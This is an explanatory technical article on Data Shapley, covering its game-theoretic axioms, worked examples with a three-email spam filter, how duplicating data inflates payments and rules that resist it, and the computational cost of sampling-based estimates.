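# Data Shapley: valuing training data by its average marginal contribution, and the cost of computing it

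## What it means to put a value on training data

In machine learning research, data valuation means assigning a number to each piece of a model's training data to measure how much it adds to the model's performance. Data Shapley, one of the most studied methods, defines an example's value as the change in performance when the example joins the training set, averaged over every possible order of adding the examples. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou of Stanford University named the method in 2019, but the averaging rule is older and comes from game theory. The rule is easy to state, but calculating it exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the data.

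### How a model learns from examples

In supervised learning, where most of this work began, a training example pairs an input with the output the model should produce for it, such as an email with the label "spam". The training set is the collection of these pairs. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are close to those in the examples.

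Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and measures the model's error on them with a formula, the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the error would grow if that parameter increased, and moves every parameter a little the other way. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the step size, one gradient step is

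θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

An epoch is a full pass through the training set, and training often takes several. The starting parameters and the order of the batches are usually random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

Low error on the training set shows little about how a model will do on new data, since a large network can memorize its examples. Developers therefore keep some labeled examples, called the validation set, out of training and measure performance on those. Once someone has used the validation set to decide which training examples to drop, the score on it tends to be too high, so careful experimenters also hold out a separate test set.

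For a new task, people usually start from a large pretrained network, which has already gone through long training on broad data, rather than from random parameters. They then fine-tune it by taking further gradient steps on a smaller, more specialized training set. For example, in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) pretrained a language model on general web text and then fine-tuned copies of it on different combinations of medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles, computer code and other collections. Valuation in such cases usually covers only the fine-tuning data and takes the pretrained network as given.

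### The utility function

Valuing an example requires a score for every training set it might belong to. The utility function v(S) gives this score, which is the performance of a model trained on the subset S. If S contains 50 emails, and the spam filter trained on them sorts 81% of the validation emails correctly, then v(S) = 0.81. The marginal contribution of an example i to S is v(S with i added) minus v(S).

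The notation v(S) shows only the data, but the utility also depends on the learning algorithm and the performance metric. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) write the utility as a composition in which a learning algorithm A turns S into a model, and a metric, such as test accuracy, turns the model into a number. Changing either the algorithm or the metric changes the utility function and, in general, the values of the same examples. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) treat this as desirable in *What is your data worth?*, published that year under the title *Data Shapley*. They imagine a training set of patient records for predicting heart disease. A given patient's record may matter more to a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) than to a neural network, and its value should change if the task becomes predicting the age at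 which the disease starts.

The definition also requires a value for the smallest subsets, including the empty one. In fine-tuning, v(∅) is naturally the performance of the pretrained network before any fine-tuning. In other settings there may be no such natural choice, and the analyst has to pick a value. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of an ordinary linear regression with 1,000 records and 100 input variables. On fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so v(S) is undefined for all those subsets. One analyst might switch to a regularized regression for those subsets, since it does have a unique solution. Another might score them as if they were empty, because nobody would act on a model built from so little data. Both analysts get the same model on the full data, yet they can assign different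 values to individual records. The choice is easy to miss when it is a software default. Diehl and Wilson point out that OpenDataVal, a data valuation package, ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

### Leave-one-out and its weakness

The most obvious way to value an example is to take it out and see what happens. The leave-one-out value of example i is

v(full training set) − v(full training set without i)

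It needs only one extra training run per example. The idea is also much older than the current interest in data. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the earlier approaches to valuation and cites a 1977 statistics paper.

Leave-one-out valuation can undervalue duplicates. Suppose a spam filter reaches 90% accuracy, and its training set contains two identical emails, the only examples of a certain scam. Removing either one leaves accuracy at 90%, because the filter can still learn the scam from the other, but removing both lowers it to 86%. Each email has a leave-one-out value of zero, although the pair is worth four percentage points. This happens because leave-one-out measures an email's contribution only when all the other data is present. Data Shapley instead averages the contribution over all possible orders of adding the data.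 Each copy comes before the other in half of these orders, so the two split the credit.

A point can have zero leave-one-out value even if the dataset contains no exact copy of it. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) includes a toy dataset of eight points in clusters, where removing any point that has a neighbor in its own cluster doesn't change the classifier's decision boundary, so only the one isolated point has a nonzero leave-one-out value. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove a general version of this result for an idealized model, where the data fall into groups of interchangeable points and the learner needs just one point from each group. If every group has at least two members, every point's leave-one-out value is exactly zero. Real data don't fit this model exactly, but redundancy is common. According to Wu's survey *Data Optimization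 for LLMs* (2026), between 3% and 14% of the text in web collections such as Common Crawl appears in nearly identical form in more than one document.

### From game theory to data

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumed that players could value any prospect, and Shapley observed that having to play a game is itself a prospect, so the theory needed a way to value games. His answer applies to cooperative games, in which each group of players can secure some payoff by acting together. It is the only rule that satisfies a few axioms. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central concept of the field, with applications in economics and politics.

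In machine learning, the players are training examples, a group is a subset of the training set, and the payoff is the model's performance. Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value this way in 2019. Jia and colleagues did so the same year but focused more on reducing the number of training runs. A player can also be a hospital, a website or a whole dataset.

### What people do with the values

One use is finding bad data. Examples with wrong labels or corrupted inputs should lower performance when added to a training set, so they should rank near the bottom, where a person can check them or a program can delete them. Another use is choosing training data. If only m examples can be used, one can take the m with the highest values, which is called top-m selection. Ghorbani and Zou also used values to decide what data to collect next. They fitted a second model to the values of patients already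 in a training set, used it to predict the values of new patients, and added patients from a pool of 2,000 in order of predicted value. The disease classifier improved faster than when they added patients at random.

The third use is dividing payment among the people who supplied the data. Jia and colleagues were building a system with a large American hospital in which patients contribute parts of their medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and the system divides the money among the patients. Wang and colleagues propose that when a generative model produces an image or a text, each copyright owner should receive a share of the revenue in proportion to the Shapley value of that owner's works. They score a set of works by the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on it would generate the same output.

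These uses require different things of the values. Filtering needs only the bottom of the ranking to be right. Top-m selection needs a group of examples that work well together, and individual scores do not guarantee that. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that published results on top-m selection conflict. Payment needs the sizes of the values to be right, and it gives people a motive to manipulate them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could try to gain a larger share by submitting several copies of the same data. Diehl and Wilson show that a valuator acting in bad faith can also manipulate the values, by searching through defensible utility functions for one that favors a chosen group. Ghorbani and Zou stopped short of recommending that people receive exactly their computed value.

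### Testing values without a true answer

A training example has no value apart from some model, some metric and the rest of the training set, so there is no independent standard for checking a measurement of its quality. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value of all the sources when the target text was a medical abstract. When the target was a set of mathematics exercises, every source except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value, including the medical abstracts.

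The choice of metric can greatly change how training examples rank, even when the data, model and task are fixed. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) computed Data Shapley values for the same classifiers under two standard metrics, accuracy and the F1 score. Both are reasonable metrics for such classifiers. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. They compared the two rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is the proportion of pairs of examples that both rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, which is near-perfect agreement, but −0.47 on a credit dataset, which means that the rankings put almost three in four pairs in opposite orders.

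Researchers therefore judge values against proxies for quality, most commonly planted label errors. They flip some labels on purpose and count how many of the flipped examples rank near the bottom. Ghorbani and Zou did this with 600 of 3,000 spam-classification examples, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 clothing images. In all three cases, checking examples from the lowest value upward would have found the errors sooner with Data Shapley than with leave-one-out values, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three. This test has the advantage of a known answer, but random flips are probably easier to spot than human labelers' mistakes, which tend to fall on ambiguous cases.

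Removing examples and retraining tests the values without planted errors. The experimenter removes the highest-valued examples and checks whether performance falls after retraining, then does the same with the lowest-valued ones and checks whether it rises. Ghorbani and Zou found both effects when predicting breast and skin cancer from the records of 1,000 patients. The test measures performance, which people care about directly, but it evaluates a whole group of examples, and the result may not hold for any one of them. It can also be poor at distinguishing between ways of estimating the values. In the addition and removal tests of *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022), most estimators performed about equally well, and only one with clearly less accurate estimates did worse.

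The remaining stand-in is a calculation of the same quantity that takes more compute. Researchers run it on a problem small enough to allow it and measure how closely a faster estimate agrees with it, which is called fidelity. For instance, in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) value sources of human preference data by training one language model per source and calculating from those what a model trained on any combination would do. With five sources, this takes five training runs instead of 31. To check the shortcut, they also trained models on the combinations and compared the scores. High fidelity means that the shortcut closely matches the slower calculation, so if that calculation is a poor guide to which data to keep, the shortcut will be too.

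Fidelity is usually reported as a correlation between two lists of values. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fall on a straight line when one list is plotted against the other, from 1 for a perfect rising line through 0 for no linear relation to −1 for a perfect falling line. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order of the values matters. Suppose the reference values of four examples are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an approximate method gives 1, 2, 3 and 100. The Spearman correlation is 1, while the Pearson correlation is about 0.79. The approximate values work as well as the reference values for finding bad labels, which depends only on the ranking, but using them to divide money would give the fourth contributor 94% of the total instead of 40%.

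## The average over all inclusion orders and the axioms behind it

To find an example's Data Shapley value, imagine building the training set one example at a time, in some order. Whenever an example arrives, train a model on everything collected so far and note how much the score changes. That change is the example's marginal contribution in that order. Repeat this for every possible order and take the average. A training set of n examples has n! orders (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so the value φ(i) of example i is

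φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. For each order, P is the set of examples that come before i, and P ∪ {i} is P with i added.

### A training set of three emails

Suppose that the training set of a spam filter holds just three emails. A and B are copies of the same scam, and C is a different scam. The score is accuracy on ten validation emails, five of them legitimate. With no training data the filter lets everything through and gets those five right, so v(∅) = 0.5. The other training sets give these accuracies:

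| Training set | ∅ | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A and B together do no better than A alone, because B repeats A. A and C help each other: A alone adds 0.2 and C alone adds 0.1, but the pair adds 0.4. Three emails have six orders, with these marginal contributions:

| Order | A | B | C |
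|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.167 |

In the first row, accuracy goes from 0.5 to 0.7 with A, stays at 0.7 with B and reaches 0.9 with C. The three averages are the Data Shapley values. They sum to 0.4, the whole gain from training on all three emails.

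The leave-one-out values of the same emails are 0, 0 and 0.2, which add up to only half of the gain. Leave-one-out gives the more direct answer for someone who wants to delete a single email without making the filter worse, since removing either A or B alone does no harm, but removing both does.

### The same average without orders

Many orders repeat the same step. C arrives after both A and B in the first and third rows of the table, and adds 0.2 each time. So one can group the orders by the set of examples that come before i, and count how many orders fall in each group. Write |S| for the number of examples in a set S. If exactly the examples in S come before i, there are |S|! ways to arrange them, and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the examples that come after i. The product of these two numbers, divided by n!, is the share of orders that put exactly S ahead of i. This gives

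φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum now runs over all subsets S that leave out i. Jia and colleagues give both forms side by side, and Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, reads the fraction as the probability that a random order puts exactly S ahead of i. For email A the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 each for {B} and {C}, and 1/3 for {B, C}, so

φ(A) = 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.117

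as before.

In the subset form, every subset size from 0 to n − 1 has the same total weight, 1/n, because example i is equally likely to land in any position in a random order. Individual subsets do not have equal weight. With 20 examples, the empty set alone has a weight of 1/20, the same as the combined weight of the 92,378 subsets that contain exactly nine of the other 19 examples. An example's effect on a nearly empty training set therefore counts for a lot. An exact calculation needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the full training set, which is eight scores for the three emails and more than a million for 20 examples.

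### Four axioms

The main argument for averaging this way rather than another is Shapley's theorem. As Rozemberczki and colleagues state it, a rule that gives each player one number satisfies the null player, symmetry, linearity and efficiency axioms if and only if it is the Shapley value.

Under the null player axiom, an example has zero value if adding it leaves the score of every subset unchanged. Neither A nor B is a null player, although each adds nothing once the other is present. Exact null players are probably rare in real data, because almost any example shifts a model's parameters a little. An example with zero value is not necessarily a null player, because it can help some subsets and harm others so that its contributions average to zero.

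Under the symmetry axiom, two examples that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them have the same value. Jia and colleagues note that the names of the people who supply the data play no role. Only the effect on the score matters, so a record from an expensive clinical trial and one that cost nothing to collect have the same value if the model learns equally from them. The converse fails here too, since two examples with equal values need not be interchangeable, as Tian and colleagues point out.

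Under the linearity axiom, if one utility function is the sum of two others, an example's value under it is the sum of its values under those two. Doubling the utility function doubles every value. Narahari illustrates the axiom with a cricket match in which winning the toss matters. A player's expected payoff before the toss should equal the average of the payoffs after winning and after losing it, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Likewise, a data buyer who does not yet know which of two tasks the model will perform should value an example at the average of its values for the two tasks, weighted by the probability of each.

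Efficiency means that the values add up to the total gain, v(all) − v(∅). The marginal contributions in each order add up to this gain, so their averages do too. In the table above, each row takes accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9, so the contributions in each row sum to 0.4, as do the averages. Many authors set v(∅) = 0 to simplify the formula. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that this loses no generality, because subtracting v(∅) from every score leaves all marginal contributions unchanged.

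Changing v(∅) while leaving the other scores alone changes the values. Suppose an analyst argues that a filter with no training data is not a filter and gives it a score of 0 instead of 0.5. Each email comes first in a third of the orders, so each value rises by 0.5/3, to 0.283, 0.283 and 0.333. The ranking stays the same, but C's share of the total drops from 42% to 37%, which would matter if payments were based on these shares.

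Authors count the axioms differently. Narahari uses three, because the "carrier" axiom in those notes combines the null player axiom with efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou also list three in their 2019 preprint, but these are the null player, symmetry and additivity (the part of linearity about sums), without efficiency. They conclude that any rule meeting the three must have the form

φ(i) = C × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (number of subsets of size |S| that leave out i)

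where C is an arbitrary constant. Setting C = 1/n gives the standard Shapley value.

That conclusion is too strong, because the three conditions allow values that differ by more than a constant factor. Leave-one-out meets all three: it gives null players zero, interchangeable examples equal values, and, when two performance measures are added, each example the sum of its values under the two. Yet in the email game its values are 0, 0 and 0.2, and no constant factor turns the Shapley values of 0.117, 0.117 and 0.167 into those. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes more exactly what the conditions allow. Any weighted average of marginal contributions satisfies linearity and the null player axiom. Adding symmetry forces the weights to depend only on subset size, which leaves the family of semivalues, including leave-one-out.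 Within that family, only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency.

Besides efficiency, strict desirability is another possible reason to reject leave-one-out. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) includes it in a list of fairness conditions that omits linearity and efficiency. It requires that if i improves at least one group more than j does, and j never improves a group more than i does, then i must receive more than j. If we add a useless fourth email to the game, leave-one-out gives it zero, the same as A, although A can raise accuracy by as much as 0.3 and the new email never raises it. The Shapley value satisfies strict desirability.

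### Adding up values over the validation set

Linearity sounds like a technicality, but it has a practical use. Accuracy is an average over validation examples, so one can compute Data Shapley values for each validation example separately and then average them. The ten validation emails in the spam game might behave like this, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Validation email | Training sets that get it right | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
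|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | all, including ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | any with A or B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 7 | any with A or B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 8 | any with C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | any with C and at least one of A and B | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum divided by 10 | | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.167 |

For email 9, C completes the necessary combination in the four of six orders where it does not come first. In the other two, the credit goes to whichever of A and B comes second.

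Unlike the totals, the table shows that C does nothing for emails 6 and 7, and that email 8 depends on C alone. The analyst can also change the mix of validation emails without training any more models. If emails like number 9 turn out to be twice as common as expected, their row counts twice. Ghorbani and Zou justify the axiom by noting that developers usually measure performance by summing the model's errors over individual test points. Jia and colleagues instead consider several applications that use the same data, each with its own utility function. The shortcut does not work for metrics such as the F1 score, which is not a sum over validation examples and so needs a separate calculation.

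### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The uniqueness proof, which Narahari gives in full, breaks a utility function into simple parts for which the axioms fully determine each example's value. Each group D of examples defines an artificial game in which a training set scores 1 if it contains every member of D and 0 otherwise. Examples outside D are null players, so they get zero. By efficiency the members of D share a total of 1, and by symmetry they share it equally, so each gets 1 divided by the size of D.

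A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty groups, and so 2ⁿ − 1 of these artificial games. Any utility function, after subtracting v(∅), is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. In the email game the weights are:

| Group | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The −0.2 for the pair A, B cancels the double counting of two copies, and the 0.1 for A, C is the bonus from having both scams. By linearity, A's value has to be its share of each group that contains it, added up with these weights:

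0.2 − 0.2/2 + 0.1/2 − 0.1/3 = 0.117

So the axioms allow at most one rule. The average over orders satisfies all four, so it is that rule.

The proof relies on games that learning algorithms would rarely, if ever, produce, in which a model scores 0 until it has seen one specific group of examples and then scores 1. Someone might therefore accept the axioms for realistic utility functions but not for these games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely answers this objection by proving that the axioms only need to apply to the game in question, its subgames (the same game with only some of the players counting), and sums and differences of these. Another proof replaces linearity with the requirement that an example's value depend only on its own marginal contributions, which leads to the same formula when combined with efficiency and symmetry.

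### Do the axioms suit training data?

Game theory textbooks often explain the formula by imagining that players enter a room one by one, and each receives what they add to the group already there. Most training data isn't added one point at a time like this, because a company usually has the whole dataset before it trains anything. This alone does not undermine the Shapley value, since neither the axioms nor the subset form of the formula involves an order.

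But the axioms do fix how much each subset size counts, and this weighting is harder to defend. Hart describes the Shapley value as an assessment of a player's prospects made in advance. Someone deciding whether to join a game has reason to consider every group that might form, including small ones. A company that will certainly train on 1,000 records has less reason to care what a record adds to a set of 30. Yet sets of fewer than 100 records carry a tenth of the total weight in the average. In Diehl and Wilson's regression with 100 input variables, the analyst has to choose how to define the score for these sets.

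Sometimes the order of the data matters, as when a model sees examples in a fixed sequence. Liu, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Data valuation*, give the example of advertising, where the first ad a person sees is more effective than a later one. They let the utility depend on the sequence and rewrite the four axioms to match. Efficiency, for example, now means that the values add up to the average score over all orders. They found formulas that satisfy the new axioms, but none that is the only one to do so, so the strongest argument for the Shapley value no longer holds. Defining v(S) as the average score over many random shuffles of S avoids the problem, but the values then don't measure the effect of order.

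How much each axiom matters also depends on the use. If the values determine payments, efficiency ensures that the payments add up to exactly the sum being shared. For finding bad labels, there is no obvious reason for the values to add up to a particular total. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) considers several organizations that train a shared model without pooling their data, and that care about fairness and privacy as well as performance. It defends relaxing linearity, arguing that fairness does not depend on it. For choosing training data, Tian and colleagues note that satisfying the fairness axioms does not make a score good, and that quite different utility functions can produce identical values.

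A division that satisfies the axioms may not satisfy the people who receive it. Suppose two owners, A and C, each have one dataset, and the scores are v(∅) = 0.5, v(A) = v(C) = 0.7 and v(A, C) = 0.8. The datasets overlap, so whichever comes second adds only 0.1. Each owner comes first in one of the two orders and earns (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. But each could raise accuracy by 0.2 alone, so if buyers pay for accuracy, both owners would prefer to sell separately. No division of the joint gain of 0.3 could give each of them 0.2. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving, and here it is empty. Narahari proves that the Shapley value always lies in the core when players add more to larger groups, but overlapping datasets add less to larger groups.

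### When copying pays

A more serious problem is that an owner can gain value by duplicating its data. Suppose owner A in the same example submits a second copy of its dataset under another name. The copy doesn't improve the model, so the total gain stays at 0.3, but there are now three datasets and six orders. C comes first in two of them, where it adds 0.2, and later in the other four, where it adds 0.1. C's value falls from 0.15 to 0.133, and the two copies of A share the remaining 0.167, which is more than the 0.15 A received with one copy.

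Copying helps A's owner because it makes C less likely to come first. With k extra copies, C comes first with probability 1/(k + 2), so A's owner earns 0.2 − 0.1/(k + 2) and C earns 0.1 + 0.1/(k + 2). With eight copies, A's owner earns 0.19 and C earns 0.11. A's owner never earns more than 0.2, the gain from A's data alone, no matter how many copies there are.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this happens whenever returns diminish, meaning a player never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. Each further copy raises the owner's total or leaves it unchanged, and the first copy brings the largest gain. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches what the owner's data would achieve alone.

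Without diminishing returns, copying data can lower its owner's total value. In the email game without B, A would be worth 0.25 and C 0.15. If A's owner then submits B, a copy of A, the two together are worth only 0.233. A and C complement each other, so A adds more when it comes after C, and the copy makes it less likely that C comes before the first version of A. This exception may do little to discourage copying in practice, since marginal contributions usually shrink as a training set grows.

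Copying multiplies a seller's revenue most when many sellers have the same data. With 100 sellers of identical datasets, each earns 1% of the revenue. A seller who submits nine extra copies gets 10 of 109 equal shares, or about 9%. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) uses the smallest case, in which two sellers of identical data earn half each until one makes a copy and gets two thirds.

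*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment in which two parties supplied images of handwritten digits for the task of telling 0, 2 and 8 apart. One party had images of 0 and 8. The other had images of 2 and 8 and submitted up to four extra copies of them. With accuracy as the utility function, the copying party's combined Shapley value rose with each copy, and the honest party's fell.

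All these calculations assume that a copy leaves the model unchanged, which is more accurate for features (input variables, such as a shop's record of foot traffic) than for training examples. Sellers in the market that Agarwal and colleagues designed offer features, and an extra copy of a feature usually adds no information. An extra copy of a training example makes that example count twice in the loss, which can change the model for better or worse. Copying training examples may therefore earn a seller somewhat more or less than the formulas predict.

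### Rules that resist copying

Agarwal and colleagues proved that efficiency and resistance to copying are incompatible when a market has no record of who owns which dataset. The proof compares a market where three people sell the same data with one where two people sell the same data and one of them also submits a copy. Both markets receive three identical datasets. Because ownership is unknown, symmetry and efficiency give each dataset a third of the revenue in both cases, so the copier gets two thirds instead of the half they would get without copying.

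Agarwal and colleagues give up the efficiency axiom. They multiply each dataset's Shapley value by a penalty, exp(−λ × total similarity to the other datasets), where each similarity runs from 0 to 1 and a larger λ makes the penalty more severe. They proved that with λ = ln 2, no one gains by copying a dataset, apart from a small estimation error, and the other three axioms still hold approximately.

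Han and colleagues studied rules that weight subsets differently. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all subsets, so middle-sized subsets get the most total weight because there are more of them. If returns diminish, a player who submits one extra copy of their data receives the same total payoff under this rule, and further copies reduce it. They also designed a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the Shapley weights on small subsets. It keeps symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom, but it may distribute less than the total gain.

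Applied to the example with owners A and C, where A's owner makes one copy and A's data have zero similarity to C's, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A's owner, before → after | C's owner, before → after | Total paid after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.150 → 0.167 | 0.150 → 0.133 | 0.300 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty, λ = ln 2 | 0.150 → 0.083 | 0.150 → 0.133 | 0.217 |
| Banzhaf | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.150 → 0.125 | 0.275 |
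| Robust Shapley | 0.150 → 0.100 | 0.150 → 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.100 → 0 | 0.100 → 0.100 | 0.100 |

All four alternatives remove the profit from copying. But C's owner, who did nothing, loses money under every rule except leave-one-out, which already pays little, so a seller who wants to hurt a competitor might still find copying worthwhile. The harm to the competitor is greater when the two honest sellers have identical data. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, with λ = 1, the copier's share of the revenue falls from 18% to 9%, but by the same formula the other seller's falls from 18% to 4.5%. The penalty also affects sellers who have copied nothing, since even before the copy the two sellers together receive only 37% of the revenue.

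A copier might try to escape detection by adding a little noise to each copy. This should not help much under rules that depend only on the scores. Han and colleagues proved that if a disguised copy adds at most ε to any group that already contains another copy, disguising k + 1 datasets gains the copier at most (k + 1)ε over plain copying. A penalty based on similarity is probably easier to evade, because noise lowers the measured similarity.

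Another option is to keep the Shapley formula and change the utility function, as *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* does. In the digit experiment, the honest party's value then equaled the combined value of the copies. However, the payments no longer divide up the model's accuracy, which is what a buyer would normally pay for.

A market operator who knows where the data came from can keep efficiency and relax symmetry instead. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes Asymmetric Data Shapley, which sorts data into groups that enter in a fixed sequence, with raw data before data derived from it. Symmetry holds only within a group. In the example, A and C would each receive 0.15 and the copy nothing, so the full 0.3 goes to the original contributors. In one case the paper analyzes, ordinary Data Shapley gives the raw data only half of the total when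 redundant derived data are present. The asymmetric method depends on correct records of which data are original, and a seller who can pass off a copy as raw data regains the advantage of copying.

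## Estimating the average by sampling, and what it costs

An exact calculation for n training examples takes up to 2ⁿ trained models. For an arbitrary utility function, every subset must be scored, because any one score could change all the values. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, write the total computing time as the number of utility evaluations times the average time of one evaluation. A training set of 100 examples has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, too many to evaluate. When Ghorbani and Zou needed exact values to check an approximation, they used training sets of 4 to 14 examples, and even 14 examples require 16,384 models.

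### Permutation sampling

The usual way out is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them:

1. Draw an order of the n examples at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Add the examples one at a time in that order, training a model after each addition, and record every example's marginal contribution.
3. Repeat for m random orders and average each example's contributions.

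One pass takes n trainings and gives one marginal contribution for every example. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* that the same order can be used for all the players (here, the training examples) without weakening the error guarantee for any of them.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the Data Shapley value. Each of the n! orders is equally likely to be drawn, so i's expected contribution in one random order is its average over all orders, which is φ(i). The mean of m draws has the same expected value for any m.

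An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in a particular run. Suppose we value emails A, B and C by sampling only the orders B, A, C and C, A, B. The estimates are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15, while the true values are 0.117, 0.117 and 0.167. The estimates add up to exactly 0.4, the total gain, but they would with any sample of orders, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are right.

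The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. Email A's contributions across the six orders have a standard deviation of 0.12, so 100 random orders give an estimate with a standard error of 0.012, about a tenth of the email's value. Reducing the error to a hundredth of the value takes 10,000 orders.

### How many orders a guarantee requires

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. If every draw lies in an interval of width w, the probability that the average of m draws is off by ε or more is at most

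2 exp(−2mε²/w²)

Let r be the most that one example can change the score. Marginal contributions then lie between −r and r, so w = 2r and the limit becomes 2 exp(−mε²/(2r²)). This covers a single example. The probability that at least one of the n estimates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. Requiring this sum to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

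m ≥ (2r²/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

Take 500 training examples and accuracy as the score, so that r = 1. To have every value within 0.01 of the truth with 95% probability, set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The first factor is 20,000 and the logarithm is 9.9, so the formula asks for about 198,000 orders, or 99 million trainings. Yet a tolerance of 0.01 is too loose to be useful. The 500 values add up to at most 1, so a typical value is no more than 1/500, or 0.002. The tolerance is five times as large as the quantity it applies to. Because ε enters as a square, tightening it is expensive:

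| Tolerance ε | Orders | Trainings | Time at one minute per training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7,900 | 4 million | 7.5 GPU-years |
| 0.01 | 198,000 | 99 million | 188 GPU-years |
| 0.001 | 19.8 million | 9.9 billion | 18,800 GPU-years |

The number of examples, n, barely affects the number of orders to sample, since it appears only inside the logarithm. It increases the total computation mainly because each order takes n trainings.

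These counts are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the contributions and allows for the worst case within it. If no example could change accuracy by more than 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 would need only 495 orders, but the first few examples in an order can change accuracy by much more. Maleki and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to derive the condition m ≥ σ²/(δε²), which applies when the standard deviation σ of the contributions is known. With σ = 0.05 and the same ε and δ, this takes 500 orders for a single example. For all 500 examples at once, the union bound replaces δ with δ/500, which raises the count to 250,000, more than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

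A more realistic number of orders is 500. With 500 examples, and fine-tuning runs that average one minute, that takes 250,000 minutes, or about 174 GPU-days. The error in the resulting values depends on how much each example's contributions vary. In one of Lin and colleagues' data valuation tasks, the variance of an example's contributions was roughly 12 to 18, which is a standard deviation of 3.4 to 4.2, and their average was 0.06 to 1.43, apparently in percentage points of accuracy. With a standard deviation of 4 points, 500 orders leave a standard error of 0.18 points. If fine-tuning raises accuracy by 40 points in total, the average value is 0.08 points, less than half the standard error. The standard deviation is probably smaller in a training set of 500, because most examples are added late in the order, when they change accuracy little, but many of the estimates could still have the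 wrong sign.

### Truncated Monte Carlo

Ghorbani and Zou cut the cost by skipping the part of each pass where little happens. One more example usually changes the score less as the training set grows, and a score measured on a finite validation set is noisy anyway, so they saw little use in measuring changes smaller than the noise. Their algorithm, truncated Monte Carlo, works like this:

1. Train on the full training set to get v(all). Choose a tolerance, and set every example's value to 0.
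2. Begin pass number t. Draw a random order and set the current score to v(∅).
3. Take the next example in the order. If the current score is within the tolerance of v(all), keep the score as it is and train nothing. Otherwise train on the examples so far, including this one, and make the result the current score.
4. Update the example's running average: multiply its old value by (t − 1)/t, and add 1/t times the change in the current score.
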